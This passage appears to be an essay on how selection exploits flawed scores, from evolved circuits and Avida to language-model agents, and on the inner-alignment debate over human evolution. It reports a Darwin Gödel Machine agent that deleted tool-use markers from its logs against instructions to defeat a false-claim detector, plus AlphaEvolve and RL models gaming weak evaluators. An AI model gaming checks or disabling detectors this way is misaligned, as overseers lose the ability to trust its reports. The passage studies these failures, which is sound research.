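*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment by Paul Layzell that shows the mismatch more plainly. Layzell wanted ten transistors to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded stronger output, even if it was only noise.

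Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that the measurement lasted. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Layzell could not simply have dropped the reward for signal strength, because selection needed it to get started. Thompson had the same difficulty. His earlier experiments checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed. Rewarding early signs of an ability lets selection improve a design gradually, but those signs can have other causes, and one of these may be easier to evolve than the ability. A score for general intelligence would have to reward a very long series of early signs, which would give a designer many chances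 to repeat Layzell's mistake.

### Recent cases with language models

Using language models to propose the changes has not removed the problem. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve coding agents that would less often claim to have run a tool, such as a set of tests, when they had not. The scoring program detected false claims by looking for markers that the agents' software wrote whenever it used a tool. One agent scored highly after it removed the markers from its logs, despite instructions to leave them alone. This disabled the detector without solving the problem of false claims. Another line of agents made real progress, partly by improving the records of tool use.

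This kind of result was more common when the agents could see the scoring functions. GenProg could find the target files only through random changes, but a language model that can read the evaluator can propose a change that exploits its weaknesses. Hiding the evaluator makes such results less common but does not fix those weaknesses.

AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs for mathematical problems, has also exploited loose evaluators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon", for instance when a condition should have held everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at every one of those points, although it is negative everywhere else.

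*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search in geometry for a formula whose value falls as a repeated procedure simplifies a shape. In the first few runs, some formulas used information that revealed how long the procedure had been running, such as the number of components added so far. Such a count can make a formula's value fall at each step whether or not the shape is getting simpler. The researchers spent more time correcting the scoring set-up than on any other part of the project. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise gives the mathematician the job of designing a score that reflects the intended mathematics.

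Models trained by reinforcement learning can game their scores in the same way, especially when the checker that grades their answers is faulty. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested three checkers with bugs, which accepted between 56% and 87% of the wrong answers, while strict versions accepted none.

### How common such failures are

The stories show that selection can exploit a flawed score, a simulator's error or an unnoticed feature of a laboratory. We don't know how often this happens, because nobody counted the runs that went as planned. Lehman and colleagues call their stories a "greatest hits" collection, and they relied on researchers' own reports of being surprised.

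There is also a bias in the other direction, because papers usually describe the final, successful version of an experiment and leave out many of the failed scores that preceded it. The collection's conclusion that surprise is common is plausible, given how readily researchers supplied examples, but a survey would be better evidence, and Lehman and colleagues suggest carrying one out.

A few experiments provide counts, such as Layzell's 20 runs and the contest programs that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored on hidden cases. These rates are specific to their tasks and evaluators, so averaging them would not give a meaningful rate for evolution in general.

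The freedom that lets selection find loopholes also lets it find working solutions that the designer would have ruled out. One group evolved gaits for a six-legged robot so that it could keep walking after damage. They searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how much each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the robot could not walk with all six feet always off the ground. The evolved robot did so by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

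### When the agent has aims of its own

Sims's towers were bodies with simple controllers and no aims, so the only mismatch was between his score and his wishes. An agent that learns during its lifetime can differ from its designer's wishes in another way. It needs some signal that marks outcomes as good or bad, and if that signal evolved, it may not match the fitness measure used to select the agent's ancestors.

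Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each simulated organism inherited two neural networks: an action network that chose what to do, and an evaluation network that rated how good the organism's situation was. During its life, the organism adjusted its action network to get better ratings, while its evaluation network did not change. Populations that both learned and evolved were better at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one.

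The researchers let the ratings evolve instead of writing them. Organisms whose ratings led them to useful behaviour tended to leave more offspring, so their evaluation networks spread. But each organism learned to get good ratings, which helped it survive only to the extent that highly rated behaviour aided survival. If food always grows beside red stones, an organism that rates red stones highly will eat as well as one that rates food highly, and selection can't favour either one until someone moves the stones.

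Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, give pain as a natural example of such a rating. Damage tends to hurt, so animals avoid many things that would reduce their fitness. They argue that this kind of motivation system has to evolve together with the behaviours it evaluates. A rating that suits one set of behaviours and surroundings may therefore be a poor guide in another.

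### Sugar, contraception and fitness

Human beings are the usual example of this mismatch. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which gave them energy they needed, but factories now produce sweets that satisfy the same taste and can damage health. Sexual desire used to lead fairly reliably to children, but people with contraception can satisfy it without having any. Natural selection favoured both desires because they helped our ancestors reproduce, but people pursue sweets and sex for their own sake.

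Eliezer Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that training an AI on an objective need not make the AI want that objective. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he notes that the connection between human desires and reproduction did not break as soon as farming began, but much later, in a rapid burst of new technology that included contraception. On this view, an AI's aims might also seem to match its training until the AI became capable enough to change its circumstances.

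Evan Hubinger and colleagues generalized the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). A process that selects systems by one objective can produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve another. They call the problem of matching these two objectives inner alignment. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the designer wants. Sims and Krcah at first failed to choose such an objective.

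How far humans have departed from reproductive fitness is disputed. *the evolution argument sucks*, a critical essay, points out that most people want the future to include people like themselves. It also suggests that people with a much stronger drive to reproduce might never have built the industrial civilisation that let the population grow so large. A commenter replies that the second claim is very hard to test, and that people have children at a rate far above chance but far below the maximum.

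*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts human intelligence as a success by evolution's measure, because it greatly increased the human population. The essay argues that if intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we should find the ruins of their civilisations, and we find none. This is weak evidence, because no other species is known to have reached human-level intelligence, so there has been little opportunity for one to fail in this way. Population growth is better evidence, but it shows only that human aims have served fitness well so far. People who use contraception are still pursuing something other than fitness.

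### Pope's objection and the replies

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human values and genetic fitness are far apart but denies that this is evidence about AI training. His main reason is that two processes shape humans. Selection changes the genome slightly once a generation, and within each generation, every brain learns. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection.

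The genome affects how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but a person's values form during those 1.2 billion updates. Because a person born today has a new brain that learns from modern surroundings, Pope thinks it is a mistake to describe humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. He regards ancient and modern humans as the products of different training runs, so differences in their behaviour do not show how one trained system responds to a new situation. Gradient descent, by contrast, usually adjusts the same network that people will later use.

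*the evolution argument sucks* also objects that a genome could hardly specify a brain that reliably grows up to want something as abstract as genetic fitness in any environment. Evolution's failure to produce such brains is therefore little evidence about training methods that set a network's weights directly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope infers too much from a good explanation of one case. He argues that hardly any argument from past cases would be valid if an example became worthless once people understood its mechanism and found that it did not apply directly. Pope replies in the comments that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, in which case one provides no evidence about the other.

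Another reply, from a commenter on *the evolution argument sucks*, doesn't depend on evolution. The commenter argues that a good score doesn't show how a complicated system achieved it, so we can't predict from the score alone how the system will behave in unfamiliar conditions. On this view, human evolution is one of several examples. Another is Layzell's radio, which involved neither brains nor learning.

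*The Standard Analogy* presents the dispute as a dialogue. One character expects the first superintelligence's aims to be nothing like its training objective. The other, Simplicia, answers that people routinely train deep learning systems for very specific tasks and get systems that do them. Those successes count against the claim that training never works as intended, but they do not show that a system's aims would stay the same in situations that nobody could include in the training.

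I think Pope is right that human evolution is a poor basis for predicting how often gradient descent will produce the wrong aims. Selection by one criterion can still produce an agent that aims at something else, a weaker conclusion that even *the evolution argument sucks* accepts.

Pope's objection has a different consequence for anyone who wants to evolve a general intelligence. He says that to repeat evolution's outcome, an AI developer would have to create an inner learner whose own objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it learn without supervision. He calls this an insane way to develop AI, but it also fairly describes a faithful re-run of human evolution.

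A programmer could avoid the inner learner by evolving every weight of a fixed network. But that would be very inefficient with billions of weights, so evolving a compact learner looks more practical. The designer's score would then influence the adult's aims only indirectly. *the evolution argument sucks* concedes that nobody could expect to get the right AI by specifying only its architecture and training settings, and adds that nobody is trying to. Evolving learners and then leaving them to themselves would be very similar.

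The programmer could supervise the learners, write their reward signals by hand, or correct them during their lifetimes. Each would reduce the gap that Pope describes and replace part of the evolutionary process with ordinary AI training.

### What a designer could specify, test or inspect

Designers who evolve an intelligence can specify the score, the tasks, the rules of the simulated world and the possible mutations. These determine which behaviour leads to offspring. Designers cannot specify what a creature should want, because a scoring program can measure only what the creature does. Without a score, they have even less control, and any aims that evolve will be ones that helped creatures survive in the simulated world.

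Selection also acts on properties that the score doesn't measure, which can produce results the designers did not intend. Evolved programs often accumulate code that does nothing. When most of a program is such code, a random change is less likely to damage a working part, so the program's offspring are more likely to score as well as it did. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, it sometimes fell to zero. This helped in the short run because most mutations are harmful, but it stopped the population from improving later.

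Tests can reveal whether a score has rewarded the right ability if they break the patterns present during evolution. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune tried to evolve networks that learn which objects are food and which are poison. They changed which objects were which in every generation so that the networks would have to learn afresh. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last result. If the researchers had not looked inside the networks, they might have concluded that learning had evolved. They fixed the problem by randomising the order.

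A test that decides which candidates survive becomes part of the environment they adapt to. Charles Ofria discovered this when he tried to stop the programs in an Avida experiment from reproducing faster. The system measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

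Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs evolved that used these inputs to vary whether they performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast each family of programs reproduced in the normal environment and removing those that reproduced faster than their ancestors.

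These programs were far too simple to understand that they were in a test, but selection alone was enough to make them behave differently inside it than outside. A designer can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of selection, but restarting the run after each failure would gradually make those tests part of selection too. Ofria's last remedy is hard to apply to a general intelligence, because the environment that matters would be the real world, and the designer would want to know how the system behaves before releasing it there.

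The number of tests also limits how reliable a system can be shown to be. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to situations drawn from the same range as the tests. Large technological changes, like those that separated sex from reproduction, would create situations outside that range.

A simulated creature is in some ways easier to inspect than a natural one, because a programmer can save every ancestor, rerun any lifetime and remove parts one at a time. Lenski and colleagues used such records to find which instructions the EQU function needed, and mathematicians have read the code that FunSearch evolved. But knowing which parts matter doesn't explain how they work. Thompson identified which of a hundred cells were essential, but could only suggest how the unconnected ones among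 them took part.

Layzell's successful oscillators were equally hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the circuit did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell note that constraining evolution would make circuits easier to understand but would exclude the unconventional designs that made the method attractive.

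A digital brain could not pick up outside signals through a hidden radio aerial, because its simulator would contain every influence on it. But it would have far more parts than a ten-transistor circuit, which would make it harder to analyze. If it learned during its life, its genome would not fully reveal its aims. Two creatures with the same genome could come to want different things if they grew up in different surroundings, so a designer would have to examine each adult separately.
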